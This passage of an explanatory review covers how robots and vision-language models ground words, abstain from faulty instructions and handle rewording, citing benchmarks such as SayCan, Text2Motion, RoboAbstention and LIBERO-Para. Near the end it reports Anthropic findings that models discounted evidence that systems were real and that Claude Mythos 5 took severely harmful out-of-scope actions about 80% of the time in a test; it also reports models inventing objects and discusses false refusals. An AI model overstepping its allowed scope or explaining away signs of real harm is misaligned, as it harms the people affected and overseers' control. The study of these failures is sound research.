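A household robot could face a crisis of this kind over a dishwasher door. Suppose its model allows the door to be OPEN or CLOSED, and the robot then learns that a door can be shut without being latched. CLOSED should now mean latched if the person wants the dishwasher to run, but if they only want to stop people from tripping over the door, it can be shut with or without the latch.

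### Reading single predicates from images

Even when it is clear what a predicate such as CLOSED refers to, a robot still has to determine whether the door in front of it is closed. Researchers can test this ability with labelled images. *STATUS Bench* (2025) uses pairs of images and descriptions of an object's state. The model has to choose the right state for each image individually and, in a separate task, the right image for each description.

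A system can classify single predicates accurately and still plan poorly. *SkillWrapper* (2025) used a vision-language model (VLM) to classify predicates for two real robots and found that classification was generally much more accurate than the resulting planning, partly because one wrong value can make a plan fail. One robot's model had six predicates, which could apply to objects in 11 ways. If a VLM read each of the 11 correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole state right only 57% of the time. It would get all five conditions of the dishwasher goal right 77% of the time.

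One remedy is to ask several times and take the majority answer. The system in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) checks a predicate such as on(cup, table) with five differently worded yes-or-no questions about the same image. If each answer were independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But all five answers depend on one image, so they may all be wrong if a box hides the cup. When the answers agree, the system therefore also asks the VLM whether the view is good enough, and looks for a better one if it isn't.

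Another remedy is to keep the uncertainty. Many planning systems treat anything they don't know to be true as false. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes two ways committing to one reading fails. In one scene, a radio stands behind the robot's empty gripper, and the VLM reports that the robot is holding a book. In the other, the robot has to fetch a bowl it can't see from inside a closed cabinet, and it keeps planning to walk to the bowl without opening the cabinet.

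Their system asks the VLM whether each predicate is "true", "false" or "null", where "null" means that there isn't enough evidence, and reads the probabilities of the three answers. If "null" is the most likely, the image leaves the robot's belief unchanged. Otherwise the system computes

p = p(true) / (p(true) + p(false))

and multiplies the odds of its earlier belief by p/(1 − p). Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 that the door is closed, which is odds of 1.5, and a new image gives p = 0.8, or odds of 4. The new odds are 6, so the probability rises to 0.86. The planner then takes the most likely states until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and looks for one plan that works in all of them. In simulated homes, Azran and colleagues report more success with this method than with single readings.

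The update treats every image as independent evidence. If the robot started 50% sure that it was holding the book, then misread the radio as a book with p = 0.8 from three similar angles, it would become 98% sure. A different kind of evidence, such as what the gripper senses when it closes, would help more than another image.

Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, require something like this. Their agent first explores a simulated home with a VLM, and records that an object is in or on something only after seeing it from several viewpoints or successfully interacting with it, such as by briefly picking it up. A planning system then works from the recorded facts. With VLMs of three sizes, the agent completed 94.5% to 99.5% of 200 tasks in VirtualHome, which included loading a dishwasher, and 90.3% to 97.8% of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, another simulator.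 When the largest VLM chose each action directly from the images, it completed only 62.5% of the tasks in VirtualHome and 26.9% in ALFWorld.

Most of the remaining failures came from misreading the scene. The agent had missing or wrong facts in 2.3% of the VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of the ALFWorld tasks, whereas planning from usable facts failed in 1.0% of the ALFWorld tasks and none of the others. Typically the VLM missed something small, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop. These results suggest that current VLMs can connect common household words with objects well enough for an agent to act, at least in simulated rooms where it can move around to check. The goals came from the benchmarks' symbolic annotations, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could interpret a request.

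### From the right task to the right movement

A network may connect a sentence with the right task and still produce the wrong movements. Yin and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, using LIBERO's Goal suite, where only the words distinguish the ten tasks. They focused on VLA-Adapter, which combines the language network Qwen with a separate network that produces movements. It succeeds on almost every task with the standard instructions but fails about half the time when the instructions are reworded.

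They first checked whether information about the task remained after rewording. For each reworded instruction, they compared the model's predicted movements with its predictions for all ten standard instructions in the same scene. The closest match belonged to the right task 67.5% of the time for VLA-Adapter, 51.6% for the small model SmolVLA and 94.1% for π0.5, compared with 10% for a random guess.

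They then ran VLA-Adapter with a standard instruction and a reworded one under the same conditions. Just before the last block of the movement network, they replaced the language network's output for the reworded instruction with its output for the standard one. This removed 96.8% of the difference in predicted movements and raised the success rate from 60% to 96%. The result shows where the fault is, but not that the reworded instruction had preserved the task, because the swap brought in the standard instruction's information.

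Another intervention is better evidence for that. Yin and Zhang used eight of the tasks to find 32 directions in the language network's output along which standard and reworded instructions consistently differ. They removed those directions from the output for the other two tasks. The gap between the movements predicted for the two wordings fell by almost half, while removing 32 random directions made no difference. The success rate rose from 55% to 90%, a large improvement, though the sample was only 20 attempts. Since this intervention only removes information, the network's output must already have identified the task.

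The camera image also contributes to the problem, because the language network processes it together with the instruction and its output changes with both. When Yin and Zhang gave the language network the same dummy image throughout, while the movement network still received the real images, success on reworded instructions rose by 15 percentage points.

Their repair, semantic re-binding, encodes the instruction with T5, a separate network that receives only text. Qwen always gets the sentence "perform the task", and a new movement network learns from scratch to combine T5's output with the scene. This raised VLA-Adapter's success on reworded instructions from 46.8% to 70.9%, even though training used only the standard ones. Adding T5 while still giving Qwen the real instruction raised success only to 47.3%. Yin and Zhang found the reason by giving the two networks different instructions.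 A wrong instruction to Qwen reduced success to 5.1%, while a wrong one to T5 reduced it only to 44.0%, so the movements depended almost entirely on Qwen, the less reliable source.

The diagnosis fits VLA-Adapter best. Replacing the activity of any single layer removed at most 10.5% of the difference in movements in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5, so the failure could not be traced to one layer in either model. π0.5, which was trained on much more varied data, also had less to repair, and re-binding improved it by only two points.

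These results count against the assumption that a robot will act on a sentence because its language network understands it. The movement network has to learn to use what the language network provides, and VLA-Adapter's had learned from only ten sentences, so little in its training would have taught it to ignore differences in wording. The π0.5 results suggest that broader training can close much of the gap. The experiment is weaker evidence about language agents that write out a plan, because they connect the goal to their actions through further text.

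Yin and Zhang inserted the language network's output for a different task into VLA-Adapter while leaving the scene unchanged, and the model's predicted movements shifted towards that task. In this model, at least, the representation of the goal helps cause the behaviour. The method is also useful beyond robots. Arghal and colleagues, for example, could decode a language model's map of its grid but couldn't show that the stated goal caused its moves.

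### What tests can settle

For engineering purposes, researchers can settle the question for a particular robot and set of words by changing one thing at a time. In the same kitchen, changing "plate" to "cup" in the instruction should change the robot's movements, but changing it to "dish" should not if the word could refer to only one object. If someone replaces the plate with a photograph of one, the robot should detect the difference when it tries to pick it up. If its view of the rack is blocked, it should report the contents as unknown. Researchers would also need accuracy figures for each predicate, from kitchens like the one where the robot will work, because a high success rate over whole tasks can hide a predicate that is nearly always wrong for glass plates.

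Harnad accepted that symbol grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for explaining minds, and that a machine that does everything its builders want does not need intrinsic meaning. He still expected grounding to improve the performance of robots and machine vision.

Whether a robot that passed all these tests would mean anything by "plate" remains a philosophical question. Harnad conceded that passing his behavioural test would not guarantee subjective meaning. He could agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière about every measurement of a text-only model and still disagree about whether its words refer, because they differ on what reference requires.

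The pointers problem is partly practical, but no test of the agent alone can solve it. In the corridor, the agent can measure every square and still not know whether the person wants it on the third or the fourth one. It has to ask the person, who may never have considered the question.

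## Whether the agent can tell that a goal is impossible

An agent that connects the word "dishwasher" with the right machine must also notice when a kitchen doesn't have one. The wording of "Wash dishes with dishwasher" doesn't reveal that the machine is missing, and a language model can still write a sensible-looking plan for it. If the robot goes ahead, it may load the plates into the oven. The agent should abstain (take no action) or ask, because it cannot carry out the instruction as given.

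### Eight kinds of faulty instruction

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) sorts the instructions that call for abstention into eight categories. It assumes a robot that has only a camera and a gripper and no earlier conversation to draw on.

| Category | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | "Give me the rubber duck" | There is no rubber duck |
| Ambiguous referent | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" | There are several blocks |
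| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there" | Nothing shows what "that" or "there" means |
| Subjective intent | "Hand me my favorite drink" | The robot doesn't know the person's taste |
| Physical infeasibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | The keyboard doesn't fit |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | The robot can't smell |
| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | No action meets both requirements |
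| False premise | "Turn off the monitor" | The monitor is already off |

Four of the eight aren't strictly impossible. An ambiguous, underspecified or subjective instruction lacks information that the person could supply in a few words. If the instruction is to turn off a monitor that is already off, the goal is already met and the best plan is to do nothing. The robot may still need to tell the person, who might have meant the computer. Other researchers use "false premise" more broadly, for anything an instruction wrongly assumes about the scene, including the existence of the rubber duck.

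### What a planner can prove

A planner can show most conclusively that a goal is impossible. If it has examined every state the agent can reach and none of them passes the goal test, no plan exists. In the toy kitchen with 1,024 states, a planner could do this check almost instantly for any goal. In a larger world, it may run out of time before finding a plan, which doesn't show that the goal is impossible.

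A planner's proof that a goal is impossible holds only in the planner's model. A solvable task can look impossible because the model lacks a fact, as happened with LLM+P. The model can also leave out an obstacle, so that the planner finds a plan that can't work. If no PDDL predicate describes size, for example, a planner will return a valid plan for putting the keyboard inside the cup. Someone has to foresee each kind of obstacle and write a precondition for it.

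### SayCan's estimate of success

A robot can instead learn from experience which actions tend to fail. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built a system named SayCan on this idea. Their starting point was that a language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot doesn't have one. SayCan therefore doesn't let the model write its own steps. The model scores each skill on a fixed list, such as "find a sponge", and the system multiplies that score by an estimate that the skill will work here:

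score(ℓ) = p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ).

The first factor is the language model's probability that the skill described by ℓ is a useful next step for the instruction i. The second is the probability that the robot will complete the skill (c) from its current state s. A network learns to estimate this second factor by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward equals the chance of success. Roboticists call this probability an affordance, meaning what the robot can do with the objects in front of it.

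Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot can't see a sponge from where it stands. The two factors might be:

| Skill | Useful next step? | Will it work here? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model alone would have the robot reach for a sponge that isn't there. The product gives a higher score to finding one first. The robot carries out that skill, adds it to the list of steps taken, and scores every option again, repeating until "done" scores highest.

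Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, compared with 67% when the robot used only the language model's ranking to choose each skill. The gap was widest on 11 instructions that tested whether the system took account of the robot's situation, such as "Put the coke on the counter" when the robot had already done part of the job. SayCan planned seven of these correctly (64%), compared with two (18%) using the language model's ranking alone. With so few instructions, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference is in the expected direction.

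SayCan's estimate of each skill's chance of success rules out bad steps, but SayCan can't conclude that a whole goal is impossible because it only compares skills with each other. If every skill became a hundred times less likely to succeed, the robot would still make the same choice. It can stop only by selecting "done", which also means that it has finished. A designer could add a minimum score below which the robot reports that nothing on its list will work, but the published algorithm doesn't have one.

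The language model also output "done" too soon on possible goals, for example after bringing one of two objects. This caused most failures on instructions with many steps.

### Checking the whole plan

*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this error with the instruction "move all the dishes from the table to the sink" when there are two dishes on the table. A language model can assign a high probability to a plan that moves only one dish, and the robot can execute it. This plan may score better than the right one. If each pick and each placement succeeds 90% of the time, the probability of success is 0.9² = 0.81 for moving one dish and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for moving both.

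Their system, also named Text2Motion, predicts the goal before it looks for a plan:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes the conditions that should hold at the end. Here they are that both dishes are in the sink. If several outcomes would do, it lists the alternatives.
2. The language model proposes several complete sequences of skills.
3. For each sequence, a geometric planner chooses details such as where to grip an object, predicts the state after every skill, and multiplies the skills' estimated chances of success.
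4. The system discards any sequence that never reaches the predicted goal, so the plan for one dish drops out. It also discards sequences containing a skill on which several separately trained estimators disagree. A network can give a misleadingly high estimate for a situation unlike its training, such as placing a dish that the robot isn't holding.
5. The system returns the remaining sequence with the best chance of success. If none remains, it adds the single best next skill to the plan and starts again from the predicted result. At a maximum length it gives up and reports a planning failure.

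The third step catches problems that SayCan misses because SayCan judges each skill from the present state. To reach a distant box, for example, the robot may have to pull it closer with a hook. It can pick up the hook in many ways, but only some of those grips let it pull the box far enough.

Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time on a set of simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports that on two long tasks, the earlier planners, which were versions of SayCan and a related system, achieved 50% to 80% of the subgoals but never finished more than 20% of the attempts. Agia also found that predicting the goal in advance, with the rest of a step-by-step planner unchanged, gave a success rate 10% higher than letting the language model decide when to stop.

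Text2Motion's "planning failure" is closer to a report that a goal is impossible than anything in SayCan, but it often occurs on tasks that are possible. Some of the tasks had a hidden difficulty, such as a box that was out of reach, which the scene description didn't mention. On these tasks, a version that considered only the language model's complete sequences reported a planning failure 80% of the time, while a version that built its plan one skill at a time found a plan for more than 90% of them. An agent that treated every planning failure as proof of impossibility would therefore have misinformed its user about most of these tasks.

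The system also assumes that a separate perception system has found every relevant object. If a third dish is hidden behind a box, the predicted goal won't include it, and a plan that leaves it on the table will still satisfy that goal.

### Vision-language models that act anyway

Many newer robots get their plans from a vision-language model that receives images of the scene. To test whether such models abstain when they should, Yeke and colleagues built a benchmark, RoboAbstention, from 1,250 images in five robotics datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each image and their states, and named some objects that were absent. The researchers then used fixed rules to find possible faults, such as two red bowls that a speaker might call "the red bowl", and templates to turn these into 6,069 instructions. GPT-5.4 Mini judged whether each response abstained or acted. On 200 responses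 that people had labelled, its judgments matched theirs 97.5% of the time.

The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google designed for planning robot tasks, abstained on 16.5%. The table breaks down the results for both models and the rate for all six together.

| Category | Instructions | Six models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 |
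|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | 1,250 | 41.3% | 75.2% | 31.7% |
| Ambiguous referent | 420 | 2.6% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Underspecified intent | 1,246 | 12.0% | 20.5% | 2.6% |
| Subjective intent | 242 | 25.0% | 31.8% | 60.3% |
| Physical infeasibility | 50 | 9.3% | 26.0% | 6.0% |
| Missing capability | 1,067 | 17.9% | 44.8% | 19.6% |
| Contradiction | 837 | 23.7% | 36.3% | 16.6% |
| False premise | 957 | 11.6% | 28.5% | 7.0% |
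| All | 6,069 | 20.5% | 39.0% | 16.5% |

Yeke and colleagues also looked at what GPT-5.4 did when it should have abstained. In the largest group of errors, 964 of 5,289, it picked one plausible object without asking. In 430 of the errors, it invented an object that the image didn't support. It also proposed squeezing objects to check whether they were soft, although the robot had no sense of touch. When one instruction involved lighting a candle, it treated a bowl as the candle and a nearby can as a source of matches.

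Some of the arbitrary choices are defensible, unlike inventing a candle. If any wooden block will do, moving the nearest one saves the person a question, so the 2.6% for ambiguous objects probably makes the models look worse than they are.

More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4 Mini, which abstained on 14.2% of the instructions with reasoning switched off and on 9.8% at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the model may use the extra reasoning to find workarounds.

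The standard prompt included the instruction to "respond with what you would do to complete the task" and didn't mention abstaining. When Yeke and colleagues added a policy that allowed abstaining and an example of each kind of fault, abstention on a subset of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The models could evidently detect many of the faults under the standard prompt too, but acted because they had been instructed to.

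The 93.6% figure is still flattering, because the new prompt described the same eight kinds of fault that the benchmark contains, and every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention. A robot that refused everything would score 100%. Yeke and colleagues did not measure how often the prompted models refuse valid instructions, and the prompt's value depends heavily on that rate. If 20 of every 1,000 requests in a home were faulty, a robot that caught 93.6% of them would correctly refuse about 19. If it also refused 5% of the 980 valid requests, that would add 49 refusals, and more than 70% of all its refusals would be wrong.

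These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger ones, so the rates are a poor guide to the best current models. But a newer model won't necessarily do better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, abstained more than twice as often as the newer Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6.

### Robots that fail without stopping

A vision-language-action model usually can't respond to an impossible instruction with "there is no dishwasher", because it outputs only movements. If it fails to carry out the instruction, it may have stopped trying, or kept trying and dropped something. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) set out to distinguish these two cases in *ConflictVLA-Bench*.

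Researchers wrote 1,413 faulty versions of the instructions for simulated tasks in LIBERO. Some contradicted themselves, some named a missing object, some gave the wrong position for an object, and some asked for something physically impossible. For each run with a faulty instruction, the same robot also did a run with the valid instruction from the same starting state. In both cases, the simulator checked whether the robot had achieved the original goal.

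All eight models tested reached that goal less often under the faulty instructions. The table shows four. The last column covers only cases where the robot succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the faulty one. It shows how much closer the gripper got to the original target in the faulty run, as a share of how much closer it got in the valid run. If the gripper moved 40 cm closer to a bowl in the valid run and 30 cm closer in the faulty one, the share is 75%.

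| Model | Success, valid instruction | Original goal reached, faulty instruction | Fall in points | Approach to original target in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 56.2 | 68.7% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 38.6 | 74.1% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 29.9 | 67.4% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 17.3 | 58.6% |

OpenVLA's failed runs under faulty instructions still covered, on average, more than two thirds of the usual approach to the original object, although its success rates alone make it seem the most sensitive to such instructions. Across the eight models, the average strength of the movements in failed runs fell by only 13% to 37%, whereas it would fall by nearly 100% if the robot stopped at once. Hou and colleagues call this pattern Failed Persistence. It doesn't describe every failure, since the runs varied widely and in some the robot moved well away from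 the original target.

They also compared the first 20 movements of each pair of runs, using a score that falls from 1 as the average gap between the paths grows. An average gap of 4 cm gives 0.67, and every model averaged at least 0.65 in its failed runs. This is weaker evidence than the approach to the target, because both runs start from the same point and a robot heading somewhere else could still score well for the first few movements.

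π0.5 barely reacted to contradictions. It succeeded on 95.0% of the valid tasks and still reached the original goal in 93.8% of the runs where the instruction contradicted itself. This fits the suspicion that models can pass LIBERO by treating a sentence as a label for a familiar task.

Hou and colleagues measured how a warning affects performance on valid instructions. They added a prompt that asked the model to check the premises and hold back if it found a conflict. For OpenVLA, success on valid tasks fell by 20.2 points, while completion of the original goal under faulty instructions fell by only 5.4. For π0-FAST, the falls were 38.8 and 20.8 points. In both models, the prompt reduced success on valid tasks more than it reduced pursuit of the original goal under faulty instructions. The other six models showed smaller changes or changes in the opposite direction. Robot policies like these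 learn from short commands, so an unfamiliar preamble may disrupt their behavior. A general vision-language model's success on valid tasks would probably fall less.

Training may work better than a warning. Hou and colleagues point to research by Wen-Han Hsieh and others, who trained a vision-language-action model to detect false premises and offer a clarification or correction before acting. The eight models in the benchmark had no way to respond like this.

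### Giving up too early

A robot can also abstain too soon, because an object that isn't in view may be behind the door, and one that isn't in the kitchen may be in the lounge. People are also unreliable about where objects are. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which they misremembered an object's location in about one in seven trials.

One benchmark tests agents that navigate through 3D scans of real buildings. Each instruction names an object in a particular room. In half of the instructions, a language model has replaced the object with a plausible one that isn't there, and an image model has searched the whole room to confirm that the new object is absent. The agent has to go to the room, look around, and answer FOUND or NOT-FOUND.

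An agent that always answered NOT-FOUND at the door would be right about the absent objects, so Su and colleagues designed a score that rewards searching. An attempt scores zero unless the agent reaches the right room and gives the right answer. Otherwise it scores

C × ℓ / max(p, ℓ) × min(1, p/ℓ),

where C is the share of the room's objects that the agent has seen, p is the length of its search, and ℓ is the length of a reference search. Suppose the reference search is 10 m long. An agent that gives the right answer after 2 m, having seen 30% of the objects, scores 0.3 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.06. One that gives the same answer after 12 m, having seen 90%, scores 0.9 × 10/12 × 1 = 0.75.

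All the agents averaged very low scores. An existing navigation system with an added NOT-FOUND option scored 4.2%, and the researchers' own system, ROAM, scored 6.1%. ROAM uses a trained navigator to reach the room and a language model, helped by image models, to search it. It reached the right room in 58.6% of attempts, and reached it and answered correctly in 37.6%. Its answers were therefore correct about 64% of the time when it reached the right room, compared with about 50% for random guessing. That version used GPT-3.5, which is very old, so a current model might search and judge much better.

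When ROAM wrongly answered NOT-FOUND, the cause was failure to reach the right room in 55.7% of cases, trouble recognising the object in 31.0%, and poor searching in 13.3%. A NOT-FOUND answer therefore partly reflects how the agent searched, and a user can't judge it without knowing where the agent has looked.

### Telling recognition from failure

Agents that operate software can also miss or explain away a faulty premise. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on incidents in which its models, told that they were in a simulation, discounted evidence that the systems they had reached were real. To test how much this evidence affected behaviour, researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the record and edited what it saw. Clearer evidence made it acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.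 Anthropic also built a test exercise that was impossible within the rules because its only solution lay outside the stated scope. In it, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic, with its edited records, and Hou and colleagues, with their paired runs, both changed the one fact that made a task impossible or improper and checked whether the behaviour changed too. The same test could be run on a robot that reliably loads the dishwasher in a particular kitchen.

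| Change to the kitchen | Behaviour that would show recognition | Behaviour that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | It loads the dishes | It refuses, as it would refuse anything |
| Someone removes the dishwasher | It searches, then reports that there isn't one | It carries plates around until time runs out |
| Someone hides the dishwasher behind a cabinet door | It opens the cabinet and finds it | It reports that there isn't one after a single look |
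| Someone locks the dishwasher | It tries the door, then reports that it won't open | It forces the door, or puts the plates in the oven |

A robot would have to pass all four versions, because it can pass any one of them for the wrong reason. For example, a robot that never gives up passes the first, and one that always gives up passes the second. The researchers would need many runs of each version, and would have to report both mistaken refusals and missed faults. They should also compare the robot's explanation with the change they made, since a robot that reports "no dishwasher" when the door is locked has stopped for the wrong reason. They could then put the dishwasher back or unlock it. If the robot stopped for the reason it gave, it should now start loading.

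## How errors and changes in wording reach behaviour

Removing the dishwasher changes only the kitchen. The instruction can also change on its own, when the person says the wrong word, leaves something out, or rephrases the request. Ideally, a robot would notice the mistakes before moving and treat a harmless rewording like the original.

### Three faults in one request

Suppose a dishwasher is next to a washing machine. On the counter are a dirty plate, a dirty cup, and a cup of tea that someone is still drinking. The person making the request wants the dirty plate and cup washed. The table shows what each kind of system would probably do if the request had one fault.

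| Fault | Planner | VLM as judge | VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Washing machine" instead of "dishwasher" | Stops if its files have no washing machine; otherwise puts the plate in it | Fails a correctly loaded dishwasher and passes a plate in the washing machine | Gives no warning; may load the dishwasher anyway, or go somewhere else |
| No mention of soap | Runs the dishwasher without soap | Passes the attempt | Adds soap if its demonstrations did |
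| "The cup", when there are two | Loads the cup that the translation named | Passes either cup | Reaches for one of them without asking |

Only the planner ever stops by itself, and only if the fault breaks its files or leaves it without a plan. Omitting a goal condition does neither, because every state that meets the full goal also meets the reduced one. In the toy kitchen, dropping one of the goal's five conditions raises the number of goal states from 32 to 64. Any plan for the full goal still works, but the planner can now choose a shorter plan that skips the soap.

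Translation into PDDL removes the ambiguity because each object has its own name. The language model has to write cup1 or cup2, and the file doesn't record that it guessed. Some versions of PDDL allow the goal "there is a cup in the dishwasher", which keeps the ambiguity, but the planner will then load whichever cup takes less effort, perhaps the one with tea in it.

A judge's mistakes affect the robot later, through training or through the decision to stop. If a judge takes "washing machine" literally, the policy will learn to put plates there. A less reliable judge may overlook the destination, as the general VLMs often did in the tests by Liang and colleagues.

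A VLA's response depends on its demonstrations. If plates always go in the dishwasher in those demonstrations, the robot may put them there whichever machine the person names. Here that corrects the person's mistake, but the same behaviour would cause an error if the person did want something put in the washing machine.

### Five conditions at 95% each

Translation errors compound in the same way as errors in reading predicates from images. If a language model translates each of the five dishwasher conditions correctly with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent, it translates the whole goal correctly with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. To translate the whole goal correctly 95% of the time, it would need to be about 99% accurate on each condition. The robot also has to read the five conditions from its cameras. If it reads each one correctly with probability 0.95 too, the chance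 of no errors in either translation or reading is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

Independence is a fairly pessimistic assumption. If the five translation errors always occurred together, the whole goal would be right 95% of the time, and if they never overlapped, it would be right 75% of the time. Real errors probably cluster somewhat, because a confusing sentence can cause errors in several conditions. The calculation also treats all errors as equal, although a made-up object name will stop the planner and missing soap won't.

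### When one word decides the outcome

A VLA has no list of conditions to check, so researchers change the wording of an instruction and count how often the robot still succeeds. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) did this in simulation, testing π0 on tabletop tasks from the SIMPLER benchmark and π0.5 on LIBERO.

π0.5 turned on a stove in 100% of attempts with the instruction "switch on the stove", and in 2% with "switch on the hot plate". Changing "plate" to "dish" cost it 56 points. π0 succeeded 69% of the time with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and 8% without the word "purple". On another task, adding "purple" lowered its success rate by 30 points. Even changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" made a difference of 44 points.

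Watts and Cui used a language model to propose phrases that differed by a single edit, then looked for large differences in their success rates. They ran each phrase in simulation 72 times for π0 or 50 times for π0.5. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, but a gap between 100% and 2% over 50 attempts each is too large for chance to explain.

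π0.5 was sensitive to wording mainly on the tasks used for fine-tuning. On those tasks, 44% of the pairs of phrases differed significantly, by at least 18 points, compared with 5% on other tasks. Deliberately convoluted instructions reduced success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuning tasks but made no measurable difference on the others, where success was about 50% with any wording. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy responds to language only where it has been trained to.

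Wording also explains part of the apparent difficulty with new tasks. On 12 SIMPLER tasks, π0's success rate was 21 points higher on tasks whose nouns all appeared in its robot training data than on the rest. Watts and Cui then searched for the best phrase for each task, generating 16 phrases in each of three rounds and using the earlier results to guide the next round. With the best phrases, the gap was 3 points. The robot could therefore make most of the movements that the unfamiliar tasks required when given the right words. Finding those words took many trial runs per task, which a person giving a new instruction at home can't do.

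### 4,092 ways to make ten requests

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests rewording more systematically, with 4,092 paraphrases of the ten instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite, where only the instruction identifies the task. The paraphrases vary the object's name and the way of asking for the action separately, in 43 combinations. For "turn on the stove", they include "turn on the cooktop", "go to the stove and turn it on" and "the stove is still off".

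Rewording the original instructions lowered the success of seven model configurations by 22.8 to 51.9 points. The object's name mattered most. Success was 19.8 to 51.0 points lower with a synonym than with the original name. Indirect requests also lowered average success, from 82.7% with the original way of asking to about 48% with questions and hints.

Some of the indirect requests are doubtful paraphrases. If someone asks "Is the stove heating up?", a robot that leaves the stove alone may have interpreted the question correctly. A failure to handle "cooktop" is harder to excuse, because the word almost certainly appeared in the training data of the robot's language model.

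A robot that fails may have attempted the right task badly or done something else. To find out which, Kim and colleagues averaged the gripper's path over the successful runs of each task and measured how far each failed run was from that average. They used dynamic time warping, which aligns two paths before comparing them so that differences in speed matter less. In 79.5% to 95.5% of the failures, the path was further from the average than that of any successful run, so most failures weren't near misses. Kim and colleagues conclude that the robots had misidentified the task, although a robot that wandered about without attempting any task would produce the same result.

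A plain success rate counts an easy paraphrase as much as a hard one, so Kim and colleagues also weight each success by the paraphrase's distance from the original:

PD = 1 − [α S_K + (1 − α) S_T].

S_K measures how close the main words are in meaning, and S_T measures how similar the grammatical structure is. The researchers set α to 0.5, so the two count equally. If S_K is 0.9 and S_T is 0.7, for example, the distance is 0.2. Weighting successes by this distance lowers VLA-Adapter's score from 46.3 to 36.1 and π0.5's from 71.4 to 65.4. VLA-Adapter's score drops more because a larger share of its successes came on paraphrases close to the original.

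Training on more varied tasks made little difference. OpenVLA-OFT lost 33.2 points after training on the Goal suite alone and 32.4 after training on four suites. π0.5 scored only 78.6% with the original instructions and 39.1% with the paraphrases when its language part was frozen during fine-tuning, even though freezing might be expected to protect its knowledge of synonyms.

A comparison from September 2026 suggests that newer models have the same weakness. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly released models on the same paraphrases. "Industrial" refers to models released by industry; the tasks are the usual simulated household ones. The last column uses a different set of rewordings, from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

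| Model | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Para | LIBERO-Plus, language changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 82.2% | 91.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 75.7% | 89.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 74.3% | 83.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 71.3% | 86.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 70.5% | 89.1% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 51.2% | 67.0% |

The models' scores differ by at most 1.6 points on the standard tasks but by as much as 31 points on the paraphrases. The comparison is most reliable among GR00T-N1.7, π0.5 and FastWAM, because only their runs met all the researchers' requirements for following the official procedure. UnifoLM-VLA-0's 82.2% comes from a near-reproduction.

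Models also rank differently on the two sets of rewordings. Cosmos Policy comes second on LIBERO-Plus and fifth on LIBERO-Para, so a claim that a model is "robust to language" means little without the name of the test. The LIBERO-Plus scores are about 13 points higher on average. One possible reason is that a robot can do well on some LIBERO tasks without using the instruction.

### Robots that ignore the instruction

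In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx". The robot still picked up the salad dressing, along almost the same path. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood, and when they put a can of alphabet soup there, it grasped the soup. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

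When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO's Object suite but fell sharply on the suite of longer tasks. They then kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robots still tended to go for the original object.

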